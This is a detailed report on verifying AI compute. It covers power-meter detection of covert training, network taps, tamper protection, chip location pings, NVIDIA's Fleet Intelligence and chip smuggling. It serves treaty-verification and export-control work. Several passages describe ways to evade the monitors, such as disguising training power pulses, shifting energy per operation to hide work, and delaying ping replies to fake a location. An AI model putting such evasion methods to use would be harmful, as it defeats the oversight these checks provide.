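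Only one of eight evasion strategies hid a large share of the windows from the detector. Its strongest form hid 73% of them, but the detector still caught 87% of these runs over a full day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per day. In a small training experiment, this disguise took 93% more computation to reach the same result.

Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate a main training run that used less than 20% of the hall's AI power. A run on 2% of a large cluster can be enough to break a treaty limit, and the Verifier would probably need a meter for each row or rack to find it. Periodic permitted work, such as processing a long queue of similar documents, would also set off the detector.

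Data centres are also starting to remove the signal for innocent reasons. Power swings can damage equipment on the grid, and Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that the utility Southern Company limits a site's swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second. The batteries in *EasyRider* turn a rack's sudden swings into gradual changes. A Verifier could get around this by placing its meter between the batteries and the chips. That would be less effective against the main alternative to *EasyRider*, described in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, which uses software to give the GPUs extra work during pauses. On a region-scale cluster, this software removed the training pulses completely. A fast probe on each chip might still distinguish the filler work from inference, but this was not tested in any of these experiments.

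### Measuring the amount of computation

Power draw reveals the type of work better than the amount. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on A100 GPUs ranging from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation, depending mainly on the number format. Even when the Verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the energy per operation can vary twofold with the values being multiplied. A Prover could run the declared work at the low end of that twofold range and use the energy saved for hidden work, without raising the total above what an honest run might need.

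Suppose the declared work takes up a share h of the chip's capacity. The energy readings leave room for hidden work of up to 2.14h + 0.26, measured in units of that same capacity. The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the chip's idle power. Time imposes another limit, 2(1 − h), because hidden work has to fit into the remaining time but can run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. The hidden work cannot exceed either limit:

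hidden work ≤ min(2.14h + 0.26, 2(1 − h)).

The worst case is at h = 0.42, where both limits equal 1.16. The meter could then fail to rule out more hidden operations than the chip could perform doing only 16-bit work. This assumes the Prover achieves every saving at once. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid 0.41.

If the Verifier reran the declared work, knew the chip's clock speed and could make favourable assumptions about the hidden work, the limit would fall to 0.059. No deployable method yet lets the Verifier learn the clock speed. The limit also applies to single chips, but if it held across a site with 100,000 GPUs, it would leave 5,900 GPUs' worth of work unexplained. That is nearly three times the number of modern GPUs needed to pass the EU's threshold in about a month.

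Power readings may be more useful for finding undeclared sites, which taps and recomputation cannot do. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s with cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Few businesses have such a constant load, and only six in a sample of 796 measured buildings did. Utilities already do similar work. One in British Columbia combined readings from about 9,000 devices to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut the theft by over 80%.

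Chips hidden behind the meter of a larger factory would not stand out. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios, finding them would take about as many inspections as American workplace-safety officials carry out, roughly 30,000 a year. The method also misses sites that generate their own power, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers a relatively straightforward form of concealment. The same paper notes that a steady 10-megawatt load does not identify a building as an AI data centre, because other industries have similar loads.

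### False alarms across a fleet

One false alarm every 8.8 hours is 2.7 a day, which is tolerable for a single GPU. With a probe on each of 100,000 GPUs, the same rate gives

100,000 × 24 / 8.8 ≈ 273,000 false alarms a day,

or about three a second. To bring the site down to ten a day, each probe could raise only one false alarm every 27 years.

The true false-alarm rate for busy chips may be much lower or higher. In Kimpson's test, 28 minutes of answer-writing produced no alarms, but a test that short cannot exclude a rate as high as 6.3 an hour. At that rate, the site would have 15 million false alarms a day. Telemetry would have the same problem. If 3.06% of 30-second windows are wrongly flagged, each GPU produces about 88 false flags a day, although requiring several flags in a row would reduce the number.

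Metering a whole hall requires far fewer decisions. At the simulated rate of 0.1% per day, 1,000 halls would together produce about one false alarm a day. But a small run can go undetected among the hall's other work.

The Verifier could put a probe on each chip and respond only when many alarms go off at once. Suppose each GPU spends 0.1% of its time in false alarm, the top of the range that Kimpson measured for an idle chip. If false alarms are independent, a group of 1,000 GPUs would have one on average at any moment and would almost never have 20 at once. A secret run on the whole group should set off nearly all the probes. But a software update could also change the current of every chip at the same moment. The Prover would have to announce each update so that inspectors could make a new reference, and each time the Prover would have another opportunity to corrupt it.

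Another option is to monitor fewer chips. If a secret run uses 2% of a site's GPUs, 150 randomly placed probes have a 95% chance of covering at least one of those GPUs. The probes would produce about 400 false alarms a day. The Prover must not know which chips the Verifier is monitoring, or it will keep secret work off them. Inspectors could fit identical clamps to every GPU and record from a changing random selection.

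Frequent alarms are also less of a burden if people don't have to investigate each one. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but does not count as a violation. The inquiry could begin with an automatic rerun of the work that the Prover declared for that chip and minute. At 273,000 alarms a day, rerunning one minute for each would keep about 190 similar GPUs busy, or 0.2% of the site. At 15 million a day, it would take about 10,500 GPUs, which is too many. An alarm on an idle chip would have to be explained another way, since there is no work to rerun.

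Used this way, sensors would direct recomputation towards suspicious moments instead of relying entirely on random sampling. They could also provide the independent second check that attestation needs. The best place to start would be a hall that serves a few approved models with software that rarely changes. At a research site where developers try new programs every day, the reference would always be out of date.

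## Cost estimates and pilots of installing taps

Unlike a power probe, which clamps around a cable, a network tap has to be inserted into the link. Technicians have to interrupt the link to install it and add equipment that can keep up with the traffic. Guards then have to make sure that nobody runs a second cable to bypass the tap. The cost and waiting time depend mainly on which cables the Verifier wants to watch.

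The most detailed estimates are in Cankaya's April 2026 research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. Cankaya advocates taps, and engineers at Amodo Design, which is developing them, commented on the note. The note estimates costs and timetables from retail prices and rough arithmetic, but some of its inputs are measurements, including DeepSeek's published token rates, Meta's readings from its own optical links and laboratory tests of light receivers.

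### The parts of a tap

The simplest kind of tap is passive. A technician inserts a splitter into an optical fibre. The splitter diverts a fixed share of the light, perhaps 10%, into a second fibre, and the rest continues to its destination. A receiver turns the diverted light into electrical signals. The receiver is usually half of a transceiver, the plug-in module that sends and receives light at each end of a cable.

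The signals then go to a hashing device, typically a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. An FPGA can hash traffic without running software. Cankaya calculates that hashing 400 gigabits a second and reading the packets' addressing information would take less than a quarter of a mid-range FPGA that sells for about $4,000.

An active tap, such as the gateway with a warden, receives and forwards all the traffic, so it needs two transceivers per link. If an active tap fails, the link goes down, whereas a passive splitter needs no power.

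The Prover stores most of the data, and the Verifier keeps only 32-byte hashes. At the 100,000-GPU site in the gateway study, with one hash for every 100 single-token packets, the hashes take up about 2 petabytes a year, less than 0.2% of what the Prover stores.

### Exchanges, security agencies and wiretaps

Several industries already use such equipment routinely. European financial rules require timestamped records usable as legal evidence, and the German stock exchange's taps provide them. One commercial device that Cankaya lists captures 100 gigabits a second, timestamps packets to within 100 picoseconds and stores 60 terabytes. A network card from the German company Infodas is approved for NATO material classified as secret. The card's FPGA gets its final configuration in a secure facility after manufacture, which makes it harder for a chip factory to plant a useful flaw.

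Governments use similar equipment to investigate cyberattacks. According to Cankaya's working paper, until May 2026 a White House memorandum required US civilian agencies at the highest of four logging levels to keep full copies of their traffic for 72 hours. The paper also cites lawful interception, in which telephone and internet companies copy a suspect's communications for the police. One supplier has installed passive devices for this purpose at roughly 100 American service providers.

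These uses are good evidence that taps can copy fast traffic reliably for years. They are weaker evidence that taps would work against an unwilling state, because a telephone company that assists the police has little reason to build a hidden route around the equipment.

### The edge of the data centre

Traffic between a data centre and the outside world leaves the building on a few fibres, so a small number of taps can cover it. Cankaya started with a standard unit of 32 servers and 256 H100 or H200 GPUs. At the rates DeepSeek published for its own service, the unit would write about 385,000 tokens a second. Each token travels in a wrapper of about 250 bytes, which gives

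385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes a second,

or 0.77 gigabits. A site with 200,000 GPUs has about 780 such units and would send out about 600 gigabits a second.

Cankaya then multiplied this by 100 to allow for other traffic. Handling the resulting 60 terabits a second would take about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. Epoch AI put the cost of xAI's Colossus 1, a site with 200,000 GPUs, at about $9.3 billion. The taps would cost just under 0.01% of that amount.

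The factor of 100 is a guess, because Cankaya had no data on what crosses the edge of a working AI data centre. It leaves room for the faster inference that Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume, which would raise token traffic about sevenfold. Image traffic also seems to fit. In Cankaya's test on H100s, a fast image generator produced about 300 times as much data per GPU-hour as a language model, but the wrapper around each text token inflates text traffic by a similar order of magnitude. Large file transfers between sites are harder to predict.

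Even if the estimate were ten times too low, the hardware would be only 0.1% of the site's cost, so reliability matters more than the price of parts. Cankaya assumes that one unit earns about $100,000 a day from selling tokens. At that rate, a fault that disconnected all 780 units would lose $3.3 million in an hour, nearly four times the price of the taps. Any operator would insist on spare devices and a way to switch to them without leaving a link unmonitored.

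### The networks inside

Taps at the edge may miss work whose instructions and results fit into a small covert channel. Taps inside the data centre would give the Verifier another chance to detect it. Besides the network that joins the GPU servers, many sites have a storage network, which carries datasets and saved models. The table gives Cankaya's estimates for each location, with the storage figures recalculated from the note's component prices.

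| Location | What the taps capture | Parts, as a share of the facility's cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the site | Prompts, answers, files, management traffic | Under 0.01% | All traffic |
| Storage network | Models and datasets loaded, copies of models saved | 0.3–0.5%, or 0.6–0.8% if the transceivers need replacing | All traffic, as hashes |
| Network between GPU servers | Training updates and intermediate results | 0.2–1.5% | Random samples |

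Storage traffic comes in bursts. In DeepSeek's published figures, it peaks at about 40 gigabytes a second and averages 3. Cankaya proposes letting several units share one bank of hashing chips, which works if the Prover avoids loading models everywhere at once.

Traffic between GPU servers is too heavy to record in full. The links that join one 256-GPU unit to the others can carry about 205 terabits a second, counting both directions. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every link and connecting the splitters to an optical switch, which steers light from one fibre to another. The switch would select one of 256 links at random, and a single FPGA would process about 0.01% of the total traffic. The Prover could not tell which link the Verifier was watching.

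By the sampling rule, this could be enough. If a secret training run produced 1% of the traffic, 300 random captures would have a 95% chance of including some of it. Each capture would need a label giving the job, the training step and the part of the model it came from. Without labels, the Verifier would have to search an enormous rerun for a match. The labels would take up little bandwidth, but the Prover would have to change its software to add them.

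A hash is also less useful here than at the edge. The Prover cannot store all this traffic, and if it recreates a captured piece with one rounding difference, the hashes won't match. Cankaya suggests the tap could store the captured numbers themselves. That would put pieces of the Prover's training run into a device the Verifier supplied, so the device would need much stricter protection than one that holds only hashes.

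### Too little light

A splitter takes light from a link that may have little margin for loss. For one common type of 400-gigabit link, the stricter limit in Cankaya's note is a loss of 2.7 decibels, so at least about 54% of the light must arrive. The four plug connections in NVIDIA's reference layout let through about 72%. A splitter that diverts a tenth of the light, and loses a little more in the joints, would reduce this to about 60%.

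That is enough for a link in good condition. But Meta's measurements show that the light received varies widely across its data centres, and lasers weaken with age. Cankaya concludes that a splitter that weakens a link's light by even half a decibel, about 11%, would measurably raise the failure rate across a large site. Training is especially sensitive because a brief fault on one link can disrupt a job that depends on all of them.

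Diverting only 5% of the light would be safer for the link but leave less for the tap to read. With a 10% splitter, the tap would receive between 0.1 and 0.2 milliwatts. The best ordinary receiver that Cankaya found in published tests needs about 0.11 milliwatts at the signalling speed of current 400-gigabit links. At twice that speed, which 1.6-terabit links use, the best one needs 0.33 milliwatts. More sensitive receivers are mass-produced for the slower speed, but the faster links would probably need optical amplifiers, which would cost hundreds to thousands of dollars for each link being observed at a given moment.

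Many short links use multimode fibre, a cheaper type for which no suitable amplifier exists, so the operator would have to replace the transceivers and fibre at one level of the network. Cankaya estimates that this would cost about 0.1% of the facility's cost if the builder orders the right parts at the start, and 1% as a retrofit.

Some links also stripe their traffic, dividing one stream among several fibres. A standard 400-gigabit multimode link uses eight fibres in each direction, so a tap on one fibre would capture an eighth of the data. To reconstruct the stream, the tap has to collect and align all eight parts, and the optical switch has to select all eight fibres together. Cankaya's parts list has one splitter per link, which would be too few for striped links.

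### Copper and encryption

Light splitters don't work inside a rack such as the NVL72, where the GPUs exchange data over copper. A copper tap has to read the electrical signal and send it on. The switch manufacturer could build copying into its chips, or the maker of retimers (small devices that refresh a signal on its way) could add an output for the Verifier. Current retimers delay a signal by about 60 nanoseconds per pass. Both options depend on a manufacturer's cooperation, and Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before production could start.

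The blind spot is growing. NVIDIA plans a copper-connected system with 576 GPUs, which Cankaya thinks could train what counted as a leading model in April 2026. Google's pods can hold more than 9,000 of its own AI chips, joined by optical links that send light both ways through the same fibre and have almost no light to spare for a splitter. A whole training run could take place inside one pod, so the Verifier would have to rely on monitoring the edge and the storage network to detect what went in and came out.

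If the operator holds the encryption keys, it can save them and supply them later to decrypt a tap's recordings for a check. With confidential computing, the hardware hides the keys even from the operator, so nobody could decrypt the recorded traffic afterwards. This complicates the plan of Harack and colleagues to run confidential computing and network hardware side by side. The parties would have to leave the monitored links unencrypted or place a device on them that takes part in the encryption. In April 2026, AI chips from Google, Amazon and AMD did not encrypt chip-to-chip links, but NVIDIA was moving towards encrypting all of its own.

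### Enough parts for the world

Cankaya used Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI chips had the computing power of about 15 million H100s, which could reach 100 million by 2027. The published parts totals are meant for 15 million GPUs but match the quantities needed for 100 million. The table shows totals for both numbers of GPUs, scaled up from the parts list for a 256-GPU unit with taps on the storage network and one level of the network between GPU servers.

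| Part | For 15 million GPUs | For 100 million GPUs | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical switches | 59,000 | 391,000 | About 10,000 made in 2023; over 50,000 forecast for 2029 |
| Transceivers, if every unit needs new ones | 38 million | 250 million | About 71 million of the fastest types forecast for 2026 |
| FPGAs | 0.2–0.4 million | 1.6–2.7 million | Probably a few million a year |
| Splitters | 19 million | 125 million | About 200 million for China Mobile alone in 2025–27 |

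Optical switches are the tightest constraint. At the production rate forecast for 2029, making the smaller total would take more than a year and the larger one nearly eight years, even if no other customer bought any. Cankaya thinks manufacturers could make far more if somebody ordered them, and market forecasts have risen. Fewer switches may also be needed, because a newer chip counts as several H100s but doesn't need several times as many cables.

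Taps at the edge need no optical switches and few of the other parts. At Colossus's ratio of 150 FPGAs to 200,000 GPUs, 15 million GPUs would need about 11,000 FPGAs and 23,000 transceivers. Cankaya therefore expects installation to start with taps at the edge, followed by the storage network over several months to a year and sampling between GPU servers over several years unless governments treat it as urgent.

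### Guards, cameras and inspections

None of these prices includes the cost of checking that nobody has tampered with the taps. Cankaya's working paper assumes that the parties continuously watch the perimeter, the cabling of the taps, and everyone who enters, including which machines they touch. Sensors would detect suspicious radio signals or sound and send the Verifier only an alarm. Inspectors would check random samples of splitters, sensors and seals. They would have to establish who made each device, since either side might swap in a copy.

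MIRI estimates that enclosures, filters, jammers and sensors for a group of eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000 in parts. At $4 million a rack, that is 0.1–0.5% of the hardware cost, at least ten times the share for taps at the edge. The range is wide mainly because the cost of mass-produced power filters is unknown. Other parts are cheap but unusual. A sheet of tempered glass under each rack would shatter if someone drilled up from a tunnel. Cooling water would fall through air in a transparent tank so that sound could not carry a message along the pipe.

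Staff would probably cost more than the taps. Keeping one guard post occupied day and night takes about five people. No published estimate gives the number of posts a site would need, but as an illustration, 20 posts would require 100 guards. At $100,000 each, they would cost $10 million a year, more than 11 times the one-time price of the edge taps. The cost would double if each side insisted on its own guard at every post.

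Inspection methods vary widely in speed and cost. An inspector can switch on a transmitter inside an enclosure and measure how much signal leaks out, a test that is easy to repeat at most of a site's enclosures. Taking ten racks apart would destroy or disable about $40 million of equipment. If 2% of a site's 1,400 racks contained hidden transmitters, taking ten apart would have only an 18% chance of finding one. A 95% chance would require taking apart about 140 racks, a tenth of the site. MIRI points out that inspectors could instead destroy only the cheaper components that make the best hiding places.

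### The estimates against the requirements

Cankaya's working paper limits the cost of a retrofit to 10% of the site's cost, and ideally 1%. Taps at the edge use almost none of this. The enclosures and the Prover's hard drives cost the most, with the drives alone at roughly 0.5% of the site's cost. The total, including the edge taps, is about 0.6–1%. Adding taps on both inner networks would raise it to 1.1–3%, which is above the preferred limit but well below the upper one. Guards, inspections and the evaluation room would cost extra.

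The paper's design is also meant to be deployable within weeks or months, using only proven technology. An order for 150 FPGAs and 300 transceivers is small enough to fill quickly. Finished devices would take longer to obtain, because Cankaya knows of no commercial product that hashes traffic at these speeds. Engineers would also have to test how the two sides' processors check each other, and how they raise an alarm that a hostile state can't suppress. How to install the taps securely and power them is still undecided. A timetable of months is plausible for a first version that records traffic at the edge, but not for a system that a state has tried hard to break.

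Using three FPGAs from separate suppliers on each link, to avoid a single chain of trust, would raise the cost at the edge to about $2.4 million, still less than 0.03% of the site's cost. Securing the taps during delivery may be harder. Cankaya warns that a Verifier could mix a few tampered-with taps in with the genuine ones, and suggests monitoring the devices all the way from the factory. The Prover would also need passive splitters on both sides of an active tap to confirm that the tap does not alter commands sent to the Prover's machines.

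### The first pilots

Amodo Design's 2026 post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes projects at two companies that have begun testing such equipment on real AI servers. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. The pilot will use DiFR, the statistical check that tolerates rounding differences, to compare outputs. Amodo is also studying how well splitters work at the speeds of current links.

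Lucid Computing is fitting monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the equipment, controls the technical side of the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This should make the findings more credible than those from a company's own tests. The tests may still understate what a state could do with years of preparation and its own chip laboratories.

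The post reports no results from either pilot, so they don't yet support the cost estimates or show that the equipment can withstand an attack. Amodo's pilot could measure how much ordinary traffic a rerun can account for and how often honest work fails the check, neither of which the estimates include. Checking a rack of H200s on other H200s would be a favourable case, since DiFR is most sensitive when both machines are the same type. Neither pilot uses the newer racks that connect 72 GPUs with copper.

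The choice of parts will also affect how far the results apply to the device that a treaty would use. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in early 2026 where engineers weighed programmable network cards against custom FPGAs for the first demonstrations. The cards are easier to experiment with, but FPGAs are more secure. A demonstration with cards could show that the records are complete and the checks work, but a red team would learn little from it about the treaty device.

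The workshop's attendees, about 40 people, considered the field short of engineers and money, and found that China had essentially no community working on treaty verification. Money could shorten the wait for optical switches, but the design requires each side to build and inspect equipment it trusts, and American or British engineers cannot do that for China.

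## Checks already in use on exported chips

NVIDIA software that reports where its chips are already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. It is a simpler check than network taps, which engineers are still piloting. In November 2026, NVIDIA announced that some foreign customers would have to run the software. The aim is to catch smugglers who take American chips to China, but location also matters for verifying a treaty, because a chip that responds from a declared data centre cannot be working in a secret one.

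### How a reply time limits distance

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. The most developed version works like the familiar "ping" that measures the delay on an internet connection:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key that its manufacturer built in, as in remote attestation.
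3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so if the reply takes t milliseconds,

maximum distance = 200 × t / 2 kilometres.

Suppose an operator says that its chips are in Singapore, and a server there receives a signed reply from a chip after 5 milliseconds. If the signals travelled through fibre, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. Signals travel about 50% faster by radio than in fibre, but even with radio links the chip could be at most 750 kilometres away.

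The true distance is usually much shorter than the limit, because cables take detours and every router adds a delay. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a best-case accuracy of about 20 miles, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Twenty miles corresponds to a round trip of a third of a millisecond. That accuracy is enough to tell Singapore from China, but not from a Malaysian data centre just across the strait.

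A chip's owner can delay its reply but not speed it up, so the chip can seem farther from the server than it is, but not closer. The server therefore has to be near the place where the chip is supposed to be. If the only server were in Tokyo, about 5,300 kilometres from Singapore, a reply from Singapore would take at least 53 milliseconds. A chip in Shanghai could reply in about 18 milliseconds, so its owner could make it seem to be in Singapore by delaying the reply by another 35. The check is harder near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a server there could rule out China only if the reply took less than 1.4 milliseconds.

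The signature prevents a computer in Singapore from answering for a chip in China. The computer would have to forward the random number to the chip and wait at least 20 milliseconds for the signed reply. It could answer in time only if someone had extracted the chip's private key. Where each chip has its own key, a smuggler would have to extract every key separately, which may cost more than the chips are worth. A state could afford to extract more keys than a smuggler could.

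### How many chips smugglers move

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. If they were all as fast as an H100, they could complete about 1,400 training runs a year just below the EU's threshold.

The estimate of total chip smuggling is very uncertain. Jacob Feldgoise, who studied chip tracking at CSET, told Tavenner that indictments and press investigations have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum for the total. Researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS used such reports to model the total statistically, but nobody knows what share of the smuggling investigators have detected. The total is twice what they have found if they detected half of it, but ten times as much if they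 detected only a tenth.

American prosecutors have accused smuggling rings of trying to move more than $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips to China, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech*. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, just over 1% of the estimate.

Feldgoise gave two reasons why the trade is hard to police. Most chips that American companies sell abroad never pass through the United States, because they are made elsewhere. A chip may also go through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them could divert it. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, relies on trade records, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to buyers. Feldgoise does not expect these methods to stop smuggling completely,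 and thinks the realistic goal is to find and break up the large rings.

### What the CSET study compared

The CSET researchers judged five kinds of location check by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They divided one of the five, geolocation, into three types.

| Method | How it establishes where a chip is | Meets all four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit the site | Yes |
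| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends in items for inspection | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | No |
| Inventory software | The owner's systems report which chips they contain | No |
| Satellite positioning | A receiver uses GPS signals | No |
| Network topology | The networks that a chip connects to suggest where it is | No |
| Ping | Reply times to trusted servers limit the distance | Yes |

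All the methods that failed fell short on security, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. The researchers recommend that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets all four criteria, which for now means pings or visits.

A simulation of more than 10 million scenarios compared how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. Pinging found at least as many as physical inspection in every scenario. One reason pings are cheap is that a server can test every chip each day, while inspectors have to travel and can usually check only a sample.

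A ping can reveal that a chip is not where it should be, but inspectors still have to find out what happened to it, so the CSET researchers recommend visits. They expect location checks to give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evasion. Feldgoise says that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter, and that pings have serious limitations.

Pings are limited because a chip that is switched off or disconnected from the internet doesn't answer, so the Verifier has to treat silence as a warning sign. Suppose a million chips have to report and 1% are offline for repairs at any time. If smugglers have taken 20,000 chips, two thirds of the 30,000 silent chips are contraband. If they have taken only 500, about 95% of the silent chips are just offline for repairs. Waiting a week before investigating would remove many of the false leads, but it would also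 give smugglers a week's head start.

### What NVIDIA's software does

Fleet Intelligence is a free service that NVIDIA markets to operators mainly as a way to find overheating, failing or idle chips. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server, and the agent sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud. A new machine takes one to five minutes to appear in the operator's list, according to NVIDIA's *Inventory* page.

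The Decoder summarised a Reuters report that the software infers a chip's location from delays in its communication with NVIDIA's servers, not from GPS. Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* describes comparing reply times with a table of expected values. Such a table can give a more precise estimate than the speed of light alone. But an owner can distort the estimate by adding delays, so only the upper limit on distance is hard to fake.

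In December 2025 NVIDIA was still building the service and described it as optional, and by May 2026 it was generally available. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA gave no date for the requirement to begin. NVIDIA said the service already covered over 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The company will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that its products are still where they are allowed to be.

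The requirement does not mention other foreign buyers, such as universities and government laboratories. It also does little about chips that a distributor diverts before a cloud company receives them, because nobody will install the agent on them. NVIDIA could find such chips by comparing the serial numbers it has sold with those of the chips that report, but only if nearly all legitimate buyers had to enrol.

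### What it collects and who sees it

NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent collects and why. Together with the contents of the inventory report, the data fall into four groups:

| Kind of data | Examples | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Serial numbers of GPUs and disks, firmware and driver versions | Which chips the operator has |
| Location | Public internet address, city, country and coordinates | Where a machine appears to be |
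| Activity | How busy the arithmetic circuits are, memory in use, traffic between GPUs, power draw | How hard the chips are working |
| Health | Temperatures, memory errors, faulty links | Which parts need repair |

The list contains no prompts, model weights or program code, so Fleet Intelligence does not directly show what the chips are computing. The activity readings might still allow a good guess, as Rahman and Tajdari's experiments with similar counters suggest. A company that enrols to prove its chips' location also gives NVIDIA a record of how intensively it uses the chips.

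The operator sees the readings on a dashboard that NVIDIA hosts. Cloud companies and their tenants can each set their own alerts. The service keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer changes that period, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. NVIDIA also gathers anonymous fault data from all its customers and plans to use it to predict failures. It has published the agent's source code, so an operator can check what data leaves the machine, and it says the agent is read-only and cannot change the machine's settings.

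Auditors see an inventory report that includes serial numbers, coordinates and the result of an attestation check, according to NVIDIA's developer page *Get inventory report*. The page does not explain how NVIDIA calculates the coordinates. If the coordinates come only from an internet address, they are weak evidence of a chip's location, because an operator can route its traffic through another country.

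A customer can download an NVIDIA-signed version of the report and pass it to an auditor. Anyone with NVIDIA's public key can then confirm, in NVIDIA's words, that the service "produced these exact CSV bytes" and that nobody has altered them. Like a hash commitment, the signature does not show that the original readings were true. NVIDIA does not enter its signatures in a public log, so if it signed conflicting reports for two audiences, neither could easily notice.

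The readings are most reliable for recent chips. The service uses attestation to check daily that Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs are genuine and run unaltered firmware. It does not offer this check for the older H100 and H200, so an auditor relies more on reports from software on the operator's own machine. Software can also misidentify chips when nobody has tampered with it. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, an early version listed duplicate serial numbers for GB200 chips. An auditor could have mistaken this for an attempt to pass off one chip as two.

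According to the same notes, operators can have the service remove machines that have been offline for some time, but those machines still appear in the inventory report as a safeguard against chips disappearing unnoticed. The operator chooses the "compute zone", the label that groups machines by site, so an auditor should rely on the coordinates instead.

### What American rules require

Congress has not made location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, a House bill that would require them for AI chips, was still a proposal at the end of October 2026. NVIDIA's requirement is therefore a company policy, though it is meant to produce evidence for government audits. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA adopted it while Washington was scrutinizing the company's compliance with export controls more closely.

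Government rules on who may use a chip have changed more than rules on how to track it. A chip can stay in Malaysia, pass every location check and still be rented over the internet by a Chinese company. In November 2026 BIS issued an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. According to Haslam (2026), in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, the rule is meant to prevent companies from using remote access to get around the limits on physical exports.

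Under the new rules, companies need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. NVIDIA has said it will apply the remote-access rules worldwide and has asked Congress to give them a firmer legal basis. To enforce the remote-access rules, the government will need to know who a cloud company's customers are. A ping cannot show this, and the customers may use front companies.

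An earlier proposal from the Commerce Department would have tied checks to the size of an order. According to Tom's Hardware, orders of up to 1,000 GB300-class chips would go through a simplified process, and larger ones would need advance approval and a licence. Buyers of 200,000 or more would have to invest in American data centres and might have to accept on-site inspections. Such a rule would focus inspections on the sites that matter most for large training runs. But a buyer could try to split a large order among several companies, so officials would also need to know who controlled each one.

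### Objections from China, NVIDIA and its customers

China objected to chip tracking before Fleet Intelligence existed. In the summer of 2025 it accused NVIDIA of selling chips that could report their location and be shut down remotely, and attributed the discovery to American AI experts. Readers of Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) were sceptical. One asked how a remote shutdown could work when a GPU sits inside a computer and does not handle its own network connection. The same reader suggested that particular data might trigger a shutdown instead, but thought the trigger would be easy to avoid if it also depended on a Chinese internet address.

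NVIDIA replied in December 2025 that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors", and emphasised that customers would choose whether to install its Fleet Intelligence service. According to Briefly, NVIDIA attributed the service to customer demand, not to the bills Congress was considering. Tom's Hardware pointed out that smugglers would not opt in.

Less than a year later, NVIDIA made the tool compulsory for one group of customers, which undermines the argument that it is harmless because it is optional. The requirement is consistent with NVIDIA's statement about hardware, because Fleet Intelligence is software that an operator installs and can inspect. Publishing the agent's code addresses only part of China's objection, because that code does not include the chip's firmware, NVIDIA's cloud service or anything hidden in the chip itself.

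Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells NVIDIA equipment in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. He worried that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region", but he was willing to use Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get their chips approved. His willingness suggests why a vendor can introduce a check faster than a treaty could. Customers want NVIDIA's chips badly enough that the company can make the check a condition of sale.

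### What speed and simplicity have cost

Fleet Intelligence reached 100,000 GPUs within about a year of its announcement, while hardened features inside the chip would take at least five and a half years, according to the estimate based on CNAS's research. Those 100,000 GPUs are less than 3% of the roughly four million that NVIDIA shipped in 2023, and fewer than a quarter of the chips that smugglers are thought to have taken to China in two years. The new requirement should raise the number, but the low coverage so far shows that much of the work in covering a fleet is getting owners to enrol.

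NVIDIA could move quickly because it did not have to negotiate the design with an opponent. It makes the chips, writes their firmware, runs the cloud service and signs the reports. An American regulator may accept that arrangement, although NVIDIA earns money from sales that an honest audit might stop. A rival state has to consider that the US government could order NVIDIA to falsify a report or pass on what it learns about foreign companies' chip use.

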